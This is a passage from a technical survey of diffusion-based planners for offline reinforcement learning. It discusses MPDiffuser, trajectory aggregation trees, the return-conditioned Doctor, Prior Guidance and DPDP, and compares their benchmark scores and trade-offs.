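which favours plans that both models consider likely. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the physics, but it doesn't appear in the algorithm itself. Balim and colleagues present the formula as a motivation and not as a guarantee. Adding the two models' corrections together in a single step would be the more obvious approach. On three Hopper datasets it averaged 98.2, even with the best weighting, while alternation averaged 102.4.

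A car driving round a U-shaped course illustrates how the planner and dynamics steps alternate. A car can't slide sideways, so each position has to follow from the previous position, heading and steering. If a half-denoised plan turns more tightly than its steering commands allow, the dynamics step moves the planned positions onto the wider arc that those commands would produce. That arc may miss the goal, so the planner step adjusts the path and the steering together. The next dynamics step corrects the new path where it doesn't match the new steering, and the two steps keep alternating down to the last noise level.

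Balim and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 expert drives and 1,000 drives with random actions. They then executed each plan's actions from beginning to end without replanning. This is a demanding test of feasibility because the car cannot correct a mismatch between the plan and reality. Diffuser's paths were often impossible for the car. Decision Diffuser's paths looked plausible, but the car left them when it executed the actions from the inverse dynamics model. A drive counted as a success if the car stopped within one unit of the goal. MPDiffuser succeeded in 95.3% of drives, Diffuser in 68.8% and Decision Diffuser in 42.2%. The comparison does not include MPDiffuser's planner on its own, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the dynamics model.

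### What the dynamics model adds and what the ranker adds

The D4RL results do include the planner alone. The version with a ranker chooses from 64 plans, and the others use one.

| Tasks | Planner alone | With dynamics model | With dynamics model and ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 82.7 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Kitchen (2) | 57.2 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

The dynamics model contributes far more than the ranker in both families. In Kitchen, even the full system scores well below the 83.8 published for Diffusion Veteran. In locomotion, over 80% of the dynamics model's gain comes from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d.

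Alternation doubles the number of denoising operations, so a planner with twice as many denoising steps is the right comparison. Balim and colleagues tested such a planner on the three medium-replay datasets. They also tested a dynamics model that does not receive the target return.

| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, 100 steps | 92.1 | 71.8 | 44.0 | 69.3 |
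| Planner, 200 steps | 89.9 | 73.5 | 42.9 | 68.8 |
| With dynamics model, no target return | 91.3 | 78.6 | 43.3 | 71.1 |
| With dynamics model and target return | 98.2 | 81.5 | 43.4 | 74.4 |

Extra denoising alone did not help. The full method gained 5.1 points over the 100-step planner, and 3.3 of those came from giving the dynamics model the target return as an input. A real environment responds to an action in the same way whatever return the user wants, so this part of the gain can't come from modeling the environment more accurately. The dynamics model evidently also steers the plan toward states that were common in successful recordings.

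Conditioning the dynamics model on return would be dangerous in a random environment. In the earlier gamble, which returns 10 one time in ten, a dynamics model conditioned on a return of 10 would learn that gambling always wins. It would then "correct" the plan to show a win. These benchmarks have too little randomness to reveal the problem.

Another experiment confirms that the dynamics model learns the behavior in its training data as well as the physics. When Balim and colleagues combined a planner trained on Hopper's medium-expert data with a dynamics model trained on the medium-replay data, the score fell from 109.9 to 70.3. The physics is the same in both datasets, but the replay data lack fast expert movement, and the dynamics model apparently pulled the plans toward slower motion.

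How much the ranker helps depends on whether the candidate plans are feasible. The clearest evidence comes from a task in which a pendulum must swing upright without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and ranker | 62 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 74 | 66 |
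| Planner, dynamics model and ranker | 69 | 84 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 |

With eight candidates, ranking alone gained 29 points, and the dynamics model added only two more. With 64 candidates, the planner without a dynamics model lost nearly all of that gain. SAGE's picture of plans that cross walls suggested this failure, and these results show how much it lowers the success rate.

A ranker can lower the score when the robot's dynamics change. Balim and colleagues weakened one ankle of the simulated Walker2d robot without retraining anything. MPDiffuser's score without the ranker fell to 58.6, the same as the planner's alone. With the ranker, which still favoured plans that only the healthy robot could carry out, it fell to 51.0. After 100 further episodes with the weak ankle, they retrained only the dynamics model, and the score without the ranker recovered to 66.4.

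Balim and colleagues also compared correcting plans with filtering them. D-MPC, an earlier system, uses its dynamics model only to choose among finished plans, so a better model can't improve the plans themselves. In a task where a robot arm lifts a block to a target, MPDiffuser succeeded in 75% of attempts and D-MPC in 60%, although their plans were about equally consistent with the physics. Training the dynamics models on a further 10,000 trajectories of random actions raised MPDiffuser's success rate to 86% but left D-MPC's at 60%.

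### Voting on the next state

The trajectory aggregation tree looks for agreement among many sampled plans, without changing the denoising process. In *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) base the method on the idea that sampling errors are usually rare. In one of their examples, 5 of Diffuser's 64 plans went through a wall.

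The tree's root is the current state. Each new plan follows an existing branch while its states nearly match those on the branch, and each match adds weight to the matched node. Where the plan departs from all existing branches, it starts a new one. The agent heads for the child of the root with the most weight. That child then becomes the new root, and the tree drops the other branches but keeps the states that earlier plans added below the chosen child. With 32 new plans per decision on Hopper medium, about 49 plans contributed to each action.

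If a fraction $\varepsilon < 0.5$ of plans are faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that the vote among $n$ plans picks a faulty state is below

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{(0.5 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. With 30% faulty plans and 50 votes, this comes to about 0.1%. The proof assumes that a faulty state needs half the votes to win, which is true only if the good plans agree. If the good 70% split evenly between four routes, each route gets 17.5% of the votes, and a fault shared by the other 30% would win.

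Feng and colleagues found that sampling more plans kept improving results. On Hopper medium, the score rose from 74.0 with one plan per decision to 82.6 with 32 and 86.9 with 512. A single overrated plan can mislead reranking but has little influence on a vote.

The tree raised Diffuser's locomotion average from 77.5 to 81.3 and its block-stacking average from 51.4 to 60.2. It also raised Decision Diffuser's block-stacking average from 56.6 to 65.1. The paper reports a gain of 9.2 points in the medium ball maze, but the tree's score of 130.7 is only 0.9 points above the re-run of Diffuser. Adding the tree to restoration gap guidance raised the locomotion average from 81.2 to 84.0, so the two methods seem to remove partly different errors.

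The tree's vote favours the plan the sampler produces most often, which may not be the best one. In the earlier example of two routes that earn 1 and 3, the guided sampler took the better route 45% of the time and earned 1.90 on average. A vote among 50 such plans would choose the better route only 24% of the time and earn 1.48 on average. With stronger guidance, the sampler takes the better route 86% of the time, and the vote would choose it practically every time, raising the average from 2.72 to 3.

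### What the methods need

| Method | Extra training | Needed at planning time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration gap guidance | A gap predictor, trained on 500,000 generated plans | The predictor's gradient during denoising | 35 to 58 hours of preparation on one graphics processor |
| LoMAP | None | The recordings, indexed for fast search | A search and a projection at selected steps |
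| MPDiffuser | A second diffusion model, plus a small reward model for the ranker | Two denoising operations per noise level | 0.58 seconds per action instead of 0.29 |
| Trajectory aggregation tree | None | Many plans per decision | Under 5% of planning time, beyond the sampling itself |

The gap predictor is the least flexible of these additions because it estimates how one particular diffusion model restores plans, so a new planner needs a new predictor. LoMAP can use new recordings as soon as they are in its index. Lee and Choi found that projecting only in the middle and later stages of denoising saved time and could improve the scores.

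The tree can even save time, because the vote still works with rougher plans. On Hopper medium, Feng and colleagues reused earlier plans and cut the denoising steps from 20 to 6. Each action then took 0.55 seconds instead of 1.68, and the score of 79.6 was still above Diffuser's 74.3. For a real four-legged robot, Balim and colleagues reduced MPDiffuser to one plan with 10 denoising steps and executed four actions from it before replanning. The robot walked at 0.55 metres per second when the commanded speed was 0.5.

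MPDiffuser has the highest locomotion average of the four, but its planner already scored 82.7 without any correction, about the same as Diffuser with LoMAP. The dynamics model added 2.2 points to MPDiffuser's planner, and LoMAP added 5.3 to Diffuser. Weaker planners leave more to correct, so comparing these gains doesn't show which method is better either.

### When the plan is feasible but earns little

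The ball's 150-step detour is physically feasible, so feasibility correction does not steer the plan away from it, even though its return is only 0.22, compared with 0.61 for the corridor. The model restores a detour plan easily, so the restoration gap is small. LoMAP's nearest neighbours are other detours. A model of the physics alone detects no error, and a vote among the samples selects the detour if most of them take it.

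Local adjustments also rarely turn one route into another. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026) tested this with groups of robots whose initial paths were straight or slightly randomised. Refining the straight paths solved 89% to 98% of the problems on a basic map. On maps with rooms or shelves, where a robot has to go round something large, refinement solved at most 17% with either type of initial path. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) argues that gradient guidance has a similar weakness, often settling on the best nearby trajectory within the learned distribution.

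In LoMAP's locomotion results, feasibility and return are only loosely connected. Lee and Choi compared each planned next state with the state the simulator produced from the same action. On Walker2d medium, LoMAP reduced the squared error between the two by 26%, but the score rose by only 0.3 points. On Hopper medium, the error fell by 12% and the score rose by 19.4 points. Hopper's error was already small, so the higher score probably has another cause, such as plans that stay closer to the better recordings.

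Only guidance, the target return or a ranker can make a planner favor high-return plans, and a ranker can only choose among the plans it is given. In Kitchen, MPDiffuser's ranker added 5.9 points on the "partial" data, which include recordings of the whole task, and 0.8 points on the "mixed" data, where no recording completes the task.

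## Doctor: checking whether the requested return is the one obtained

The scores so far measure how much reward a planner earns. Decision Diffuser takes a target return as an input, but Ajay and colleagues always requested the maximum, so we can't tell from their scores whether the planner would obtain a lower return, such as half the maximum, if that were requested.

### The highest return or a stated one

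Some users want a particular return. A computer opponent in a game, for instance, should often play at a chosen level rather than its best. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) names video games and education tools as applications of this kind.

A budget is different again, because it sets an upper limit and not a value to match. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, adapted Diffuser to problems such as advertising, where each customer sets a budget $b$ only once the system is running. With $C(\tau)$ for the cost of a plan and $R(\tau)$ for its return, their planner aims for

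$$q_b(\tau) \propto \begin{cases} p(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau) \le b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is Diffuser's distribution with the plans that exceed the cost budget removed, so a plan far below the budget is still acceptable. Lin and colleagues prove that this distribution is optimal if at least a fraction $e^{-\epsilon}$ of recorded behaviour stays within the budget, where $\epsilon$ limits how far the planner may depart from the data. With $\epsilon = 3$, that fraction is about 5%.

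### Plotting requested against realised return

One can test whether a system achieves the requested return by requesting a range of targets, running several episodes for each, and plotting the realised return against the requested one. The plot follows the diagonal if control is perfect and is a horizontal line if the target has no effect.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether several relatives of Decision Transformer obtain the requested return on the nine locomotion datasets. Yang and Zhang raised the target in steps of 100 from the random policy's return to the expert's, ran 30 episodes per target and computed the root-mean-square difference between requested and realised scores. The table compares this error with the highest average scores. Most of the scores for older systems come from the original papers, but Yang and Zhang retrained those systems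 to measure the error.

| System | Highest average score | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS use a learned value function to push Decision Transformer toward better actions. They earn higher returns than the original but follow the target less closely. On Walker2d medium-expert, QT's highest score was 112.6 and its tracking error was 63.7. A policy that scored 112.6 regardless of the target would have an error of about 69, so QT evidently scored near its maximum for most targets.

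Decision Transformer can also fail to respond to its target return. Its published score on HalfCheetah medium is 42.6. A policy that scored 42.6 whatever the target would have an error of about 30, and Decision Transformer's actual error was 29.2. Tanaka and colleagues trace this insensitivity to the network's attention mechanism, which gives the return input very little weight.

Q-Align DT, Yang and Zhang's system, shows that the two aims need not conflict. During training, it shifts the target return up or down and penalises the policy if a higher target leads to an action with a lower predicted value.

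Yang and Zhang average the returns from the 30 episodes before comparing them with the target, so a low error does not guarantee that each episode comes close. A robot that runs perfectly in half its episodes and falls over immediately in the rest would get the same result as one that always runs at half speed. However, they also measured speed on HalfCheetah, where Q-Align DT ran faster as the target rose.

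### How Doctor chooses an action

Doctor is the clearest test of whether selecting among candidates can achieve a requested return. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*.

Doctor is a Transformer, not a diffusion planner, and it learns by filling in blanks. Training hides at least 60% of the returns, states and actions in a four-step stretch of a recording, and the network reconstructs the hidden values. When Doctor acts, it needs to fill in only the current action, which it predicts directly instead of refining it from noise. Its only forecast is the return it predicts for an action, so there is no plan of future states to inspect for walls or impossible jumps.

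At each time step, with requested return $g$, Doctor does the following:

1. Draw 300 targets at random from an interval around $g$ that extends 5% of the dataset's maximum return in each direction.
2. Generate one candidate action $a_i$ for each of these targets.
3. Predict the return $Q_\phi(h, a_i)$ that would follow each candidate, given the recent history $h$.
4. Execute the candidate whose predicted return is nearest to $g$.
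5. After receiving the reward $r$, replace $g$ with $(g - r)/\gamma$ and start again.

The last step avoids the outdated targets that Decision Diffuser's fixed request produces. It also lets Doctor compensate for earlier errors, since an agent that has earned less than planned gets a higher target for the rest of the episode.

The 300 candidates add little inference time because the network processes them together in one pass. Pei and colleagues measured 0.013 seconds for inference, compared with 0.010 seconds for Decision Transformer.

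The component that predicts returns, which Pei and colleagues call the verifier, shares most of its network with the generator. If $q_t$ is its prediction for the action recorded at step $t$, it learns from the gap between that prediction and the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step:

$$\Delta_t = (r_t + \gamma q_{t+1}) - q_t.$$

Both predictions are for recorded actions. Training therefore never needs a value for an action that the data do not contain, unlike the value learning that Ajay and colleagues criticised. The loss is

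$$\lvert \nu - \mathbf{1}(\Delta_t < 0)\rvert\,\Delta_t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\Delta_t<0)$ is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. In locomotion $\nu$ is 0.7, so a prediction that is too low costs more than twice as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

This makes the verifier optimistic on purpose. If an action leads equally often to returns of 0 and 10, ordinary regression predicts 5 and this loss predicts 7. The loss does not distinguish whether the difference in returns comes from later choices or from luck. Optimism is reasonable for later choices, since the agent can try to make them well. If the difference comes from luck, a request for 7 selects an action that earns 5 on average.

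### What a verifier cannot select

In the maze from the first section, the corridor gives a return of 0.61 and the detour 0.22. Suppose the user requests 0.40. If every candidate follows one of these two routes, even a perfect verifier can only settle for the detour, which misses by 0.18 instead of 0.21. Earning 0.40 would take a trip of about 91 steps, and no candidate makes one. (An agent that took the corridor 46% of the time would average 0.40 and land exactly on the diagonal, though no single trip earned that much.)

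Pei and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $Q^*$ be the true value of an action, $\epsilon$ the verifier's largest error on the candidates, and $\rho_N$ the distance from the target to the nearest true value among $N$ candidates. The selected action $a^*$ then satisfies

$$\lvert g - Q^*(h, a^*)\rvert \le \rho_N + 2\epsilon.$$

For example, three candidates might have true values of 20, 35 and 60, with a target of 45. A perfect verifier picks the second and misses by 10. A verifier with errors of up to 4 might rate the second at 31 and the third at 56. It would then pick the third and miss by 15, within the bound of 18.

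Adding candidates reduces the first term but not the verifier's error. If the generator produces values close to the target often enough, the expected gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. When Pei and colleagues raised $N$ from 2 to 300 in a test on Hopper medium-replay without the best 10% of the data, realised returns moved closer to the targets.

The bound covers a single decision. It does not limit the error over a whole episode, where verifier errors and chance events can accumulate.

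### Three targets in a maze

Pei and colleagues illustrate Doctor's control in the smallest D4RL maze, using a version that gives a reward of $e^{-d}$ at every step, where $d$ is the ball's distance from the goal. An episode lasts 300 steps.

| Requested return | Realised return |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37.80 |
| 40 | 46.85 |
| 80 | 80.16 |

The obtained returns are in the same order as the requested ones, and the highest is almost exactly on target, but the lowest request produced nearly four times the return requested. Pei and colleagues present these runs only as a qualitative illustration, and three trajectories are too few to establish how accurate Doctor usually is.

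The reward function helps explain why the planner misses a target of 10. Every step gives a positive reward, even if the ball doesn't move. Without discounting, a total of 10 means an average reward of 0.033 per step, which requires the ball's average distance from the goal to be at least 3.4 units. That may be impossible in such a small maze. Once the total passes 10, the remaining target is also negative, and the agent can't reach it because no action lowers the total.

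### When the best recordings are missing

For the main experiment, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return trajectories from the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data. They then requested returns across the remaining range and beyond it, and compared Doctor with Decision Transformer and with MTM, an earlier masked-trajectory Transformer without a verifier.

Decision Transformer often missed the requested return where few recordings remained. MTM was usually closer, and Doctor was closest. These results are plotted as curves over five training runs, without a summary number, but a separate test on the medium datasets gives the average absolute difference between requested and realised returns.

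| Version of Doctor | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.2 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| No verifier | 26.2 | 12.9 | 28.6 |
| No random masking in training | 32.3 | 14.5 | 24.1 |

The verifier more than halved the error on Walker2d and reduced it considerably on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the improvement of 2.5 is smaller than the reported spread of about 3, and each figure averages only three training runs. The masking matters about as much as the verifier, as one would expect if the verifier can choose well only when there is a suitable candidate.

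If the target lies above every candidate's predicted value, the nearest candidate is the one with the highest prediction. Doctor then selects by the same rule as Diffusion Veteran's reranking, and can likewise choose a candidate whose value is overestimated. In the experiment, Doctor tended to choose high-value actions once the target passed the best remaining recording. The rule helps only with selection, but the generator still receives targets absent from its training data, and the bound does not ensure that its candidates are good.

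A simpler precaution is to cap the target at the highest return in the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this also prevents a policy from exceeding the returns in its data. The paper tested RvS, a policy that takes a target return as input, with targets of 0.8 and 1 times the dataset's maximum return and 1 and 2 times the expert's return. None of these targets was best on every dataset.

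Doctor can follow moderate targets and still earn high returns in locomotion, where it averaged 85.5, slightly more than Diffusion Veteran's published 83.5. In the ball mazes, where looking ahead matters more, it averaged 93.0, far below Diffusion Veteran's 163.6.

Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor on EpiCare, a simulator of medical treatment, with targets of 0.4 and 0.8 times the highest recorded return. Compared with plain imitation, the lower target raised the return by 22% and cut adverse events by 52%, while the higher target raised the return by 65% and cut adverse events by 40%. Doubling the target therefore increased the realised return by about 35%. Changing the target can make treatment more cautious or more aggressive, but these figures do not show that Doctor delivered the requested return.

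### Why a low target can be as hard as a high one

A return-conditioned system that can earn a high return may still miss a lower one, because it has to find behaviour that earns the stated amount, and a low return gives it less information about which behaviour to choose.

Few behaviours earn a very high return on Hopper, since the robot has to hop fast and stay upright to the end. A low return can come from hopping slowly throughout, or from hopping fast and falling early. Yang and Zhang suggest that this variety makes the value function a weak and noisy guide at low targets, where very different behaviours have similar values.

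Without further updates to the value function after its initial training, simulated robots given low targets collapsed within the first few time steps and earned almost nothing, far below the return requested. Above a certain target, they avoided the early collapse and began to respond to the target. The average tracking error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0, mostly because of the low targets.

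Low targets can thus fail in either direction, with too much reward in Doctor's maze and too little here. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, on which Yang and Zhang base their analysis, covers only the second case. It limits how far the realised return can fall short of the target, so a return of 37.80 for a target of 10 satisfies it.

### The same measurement on diffusion planners

There is very little evidence of this kind for diffusion planners. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) comes closest. It replicated Decision Diffuser on Hopper medium-expert and plotted total reward, averaged over ten episodes, against target reward. Raising the target above 320 lowered the total reward, although the theoretical maximum was 400. If Decision Diffuser's usual requested return of 1 corresponds to that maximum, it lies on the falling part of the curve.

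The experiment is better evidence of where the obtained return starts to fall as the requested return rises than of how closely each request was met. D4RL's reference expert earns 3,234 on Hopper without discounting, so a maximum of 400 must refer to discounted or rescaled returns. The experiment also covers only one dataset, half of which is expert behaviour, so it provides little evidence about moderate targets on ordinary data.

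The paper attributes the decline to samples that depart from the data, and a synthetic test supports this. A diffusion model generated product designs, each described by 64 numbers, after training on designs that varied in only 16 independent ways. The average reward rose almost in line with the target at low targets but fell at higher ones, while the designs drifted away from the pattern shared by all the training examples. In a further test with images, higher targets kept raising the reward model's predictions but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. A verifier with the same errors as the reward model would not detect that kind of failure.

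*Denoising Diffusion Planner* (2024) also varies the requested return and the plan length, drawing 30 robot paths for each combination. Some training paths run through obstacles and others go around them, so only the conditioning can keep a sampled path clear of obstacles. The pictures show how the paths change with the request, but they do not compare requested with realised returns.

Doctor's selection rule would be easy to try on a diffusion planner. Diffusion Veteran already predicts the return of each of its 50 plans, so it could execute the plan whose predicted return is closest to a stated target instead of the one with the highest. But its unguided plans would mostly earn returns that are common in the data, so an unusual target might have no plan close to it. Sampling plans with classifier-free guidance at slightly different targets, as Doctor does with actions, would address that,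 but there seems to be no published test of the combination.

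## Prior Guidance and DPDP: building value into the planner or its choice of action

Diffusion Veteran and Doctor generate dozens or hundreds of candidates at every time step and use only one. Training can replace some of this search. Ki and colleagues' Prior Guidance learns which starting noise leads to plans with high predicted returns, so the planner needs to sample only one plan. An and Zhou's DPDP leaves the plans unchanged and builds a preference for valuable actions into the step that turns a plan into an action.

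### Learning where the noise should start

Prior Guidance uses a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise $z$ determines the finished plan, $\tau = g_s(z)$, where $g_s$ is the whole denoising process from the current state $s$. An ordinary planner draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian. Ki and colleagues leave the planner unchanged but replace that distribution with a learned Gaussian, $p_\psi(z \mid s)$. A small network takes the current state and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the noise.

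The aim is a high predicted return $V$ from plans that still resemble the recordings:

$$\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\psi}\left[V(g_s(z))\right] - \alpha\, D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the new distribution of plans departs from the planner's original one. Diffusion models give no convenient formula for the probability of a plan, which would normally make $D$ very hard to compute. But if each noise leads to exactly one plan and each plan comes from exactly one noise, denoising stretches or compresses both distributions by the same factor at every point. The factor cancels:

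$$\frac{\pi_\psi(\tau \mid s)}{\pi(\tau \mid s)} = \frac{p_\psi(z \mid s)}{p(z)}.$$

Ki and colleagues can therefore measure the departure between two Gaussians, before any denoising. With the KL divergence they chose, it is

$$D = \sum_j \left[\log \sigma_j + \frac{1 + \mu_j^2}{2\sigma_j^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right],$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $j$-th number. The penalty rises steeply as any $\sigma_j$ approaches zero, so the learned noise can't collapse onto a single plan. With the 20 denoising steps they use, the one-to-one correspondence holds only approximately.

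Suppose one number in the noise decides the route in the maze, and the ball takes the corridor when that number exceeds 1.28. Under standard noise, this happens 10% of the time. If training can shift only that number's mean, the best shift for $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 1.5, and the ball takes the corridor just under 60% of the time. For $\alpha = 0.01$, the best shift is about 3.1, which raises this to 96%.

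*LoRN* (2026), on steering large robot policies through their noise, gives another reason to stay close to the standard Gaussian. The length of a random noise vector varies little, by about 13% for a vector of 28 numbers and 0.1% for the 506,880 numbers of a large video-based policy. Much longer or shorter vectors are outside the range the network was trained on.

Improving $p_\psi$ directly would require the slope of $V$ with respect to the noise, and hence differentiating through every denoising step. Ki and colleagues avoid this with a second value network, $\bar V$, which predicts the return from the noise alone. Each round of training has four steps:

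1. Take a recorded state and draw noise from $p_\psi$.
2. Denoise it into a plan and score the plan with $V$.
3. Adjust $\bar V$ to predict that score from the noise.
4. Adjust $p_\psi$ to raise $\bar V$ minus the penalty.

The second step of training still runs the denoising process, but training never backpropagates through it. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related method for policies that generate actions. It treats the frozen diffusion model as part of the environment and the noise as the agent's action, and it also needs only forward passes through the diffusion model.

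### One sample against fifty

Ki and colleagues compared one plan from the learned noise with reranking in their re-implementation of Diffusion Veteran, using the same planner and return model for both. The middle columns show reranking with different numbers of candidates.

| Tasks | 1 (no choice) | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 | Prior Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 60.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
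| Kitchen | 52.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 67.2 | 81.3 |
| AntMaze | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 83.4 |
| Maze2D | 39.7 | 125.4 | 141.9 | 158.5 | 164.2 | 164.6 |

The learned noise makes a single sample far better, and its average beats reranking at every number of candidates. Prior Guidance scores closer to the original Diffusion Veteran, leading by at most 1.1 points on three families and trailing by 2.5 in Kitchen.

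The tuning also favours Prior Guidance in this comparison. Ki and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 50, and the score they report for each locomotion and AntMaze dataset is the best in that sweep. The standard reranking result always uses 50 candidates. If the best number of candidates were also chosen for each dataset, reranking's averages would rise to 84.5, 77.0, 82.7 and 164.2, and Prior Guidance would lead by less than a point everywhere except Kitchen.

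Prior Guidance's clearest advantage is therefore speed, since it denoises one plan per decision instead of 50. It also takes less time than training the diffusion model itself to generate plans with high predicted returns, which took up to ten times as long in AntMaze.

The shortcut through $\bar V$ makes little difference to scores on most datasets. Differentiating through the denoising process gave nearly the same averages, but on HalfCheetah medium it scored 54.7, compared with 45.6 for the shortcut. Reranking 50 plans also beat the shortcut there, scoring 50.9, so $\bar V$ apparently estimated poorly which noise was good.

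A single Gaussian may also be too simple, since good plans can start from separate regions of the noise. A mixture of Gaussians raised the AntMaze average from 83.4 to 85.8 but lowered the locomotion average by about two points. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses a second generative model to learn the noise distribution, so the distribution can take almost any shape.

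### What an inverse dynamics model prefers

Prior Guidance and reranking both settle which plan the agent follows. The inverse dynamics model then names an action for the plan's first step, and neither method influences that choice. In *DPDP*, An and Zhou use Bayes' rule to show what the model prefers. For a current state $s$ and a planned next state $g$, let $L(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $g$, and $b(a)$ the frequency of $a$ among the actions recorded in $s$. A model that has learned the recordings perfectly chooses $a$ with probability

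$$m(a) = \frac{L(a)\, b(a)}{\sum_{a'} L(a')\, b(a')}.$$

It weighs each action by how likely the action is to produce the planned step and how common it was in the data. The formula does not include future reward.

For example, two actions might explain a planned step with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4, while the data used them 90% and 10% of the time. The model chooses the first with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.92.$$

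The first action explains the step only slightly better, so most of this preference comes from habit. Ranking 50 plans can't correct it, because ranking never compares two actions for the same planned step. The choice can still affect the return, because the actions may earn different rewards on the way and may lead to different states when they miss the planned one.

An and Zhou keep the likelihood and replace the recorded frequencies with the preferences of a value-trained policy, $q(a)$:

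$$m^*(a) \propto L(a)\, q(a) \propto m(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{b(a)}.$$

If that policy puts 20% on the first action and 80% on the second, the second now wins with probability

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.76.$$

A weaker version raises the ratio $q/b$ to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the second action's probability is only 35%. An and Zhou use the full replacement in their main results.

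### Two versions of DPDP

The value-trained policy is Diffusion-QL, and the planner is Diffusion Veteran with its usual 50 candidates. The inverse dynamics model is a diffusion model that An and Zhou train by sometimes replacing the next state with a blank. When given the blank, it reproduces the recorded action frequencies $b$, so one network supplies both $m$ and $b$.

The first version, DPDP-inf, needs no training beyond this. At each noise level it combines three noise predictions:

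$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_m + \epsilon_q - \epsilon_b.$$

Like classifier-free guidance, combining the predictions this way follows a slightly wrong distribution at intermediate noise levels. In one example from An and Zhou, the correct variance at a middle noise level is 1.75, but the combined predictions correspond to 1.94. An and Zhou therefore add a small correction after every denoising step except the last. The correction moves the action along the combined prediction and adds fresh noise.

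The second version, DPDP-ft, fine-tunes a copy of the inverse dynamics model on pairs of actions for the same state. In each pair, the preferred action comes from the value-trained policy and the dispreferred one from the recorded action frequencies. Training rewards the copy for lowering its denoising error, relative to a frozen original, more on the preferred action than on the dispreferred one. The preferred action doesn't always have the higher estimated value, because the labels depend only on where each action came from. After 200,000 fine-tuning steps, the copy chooses actions without the other two predictions.

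| Tasks | Diffusion-QL alone | Planner alone | DPDP-inf | DPDP-ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |

In both sets of mazes, combining the planner and the policy works better than using either alone. In locomotion, the policy does better without a plan. On Hopper medium, for instance, the policy scored 97.0 and the planner 83.2, while the two versions of DPDP scored 84.3 and 83.2. The action DPDP executes still has to fit the planned step, so a good policy can't compensate much for a mediocre plan.

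Most of the AntMaze gain for DPDP-ft comes from one large-maze dataset, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8. DPDP-inf scored 78.0 on the same data, slightly below the planner alone. Both versions target the same action distribution, so the increase is probably due partly to the fine-tuning itself.

The corrections in DPDP-inf raise a similar doubt. One correction per noise level raised the AntMaze average from 79.2 to 82.4, but three lowered it to 73.0. In principle, more corrections should bring the samples closer to the combined distribution, so either the corrections add errors of their own or that distribution is less useful than it should be in theory.

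A simpler remedy is to draw 16 actions from the inverse dynamics model and execute the one with the highest estimated value. This averaged 84.1 in locomotion, almost as much as DPDP, and 163.0 in Maze2D, better than the planner alone but clearly below both versions. Reranking can't select a good action that the inverse dynamics model almost never proposes, whereas DPDP makes such actions more likely.

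On the locomotion tasks, an evaluation run took 8.0 minutes on average with DPDP-inf and 2.9 with DPDP-ft.

### Contrast, weighting and relabelling

Other methods change what the diffusion model or the return model learns. Contrastive Diffuser, from Shan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *ContraDiff*, uses poor recordings as examples of what to avoid. It labels recorded states by the discounted reward that followed them, then adds a term to Diffuser's training loss for each planned state $\hat s$:

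$$-\log \frac{\sum_{s^+} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat s, s^+)/T)}{\sum_{s^-} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat s, s^-)/T)}.$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are samples of high-return and low-return states, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures their similarity after a small learned transformation, and $T$ sets how sharply the loss responds to that similarity. The term pulls plans toward high-return states and away from low-return ones. A high-return state may be impossible to reach from the current one, so a second variant draws $s^+$ only from states that followed states similar to the current one in the recordings. Both variants keep Diffuser's gradient guidance at planning time.

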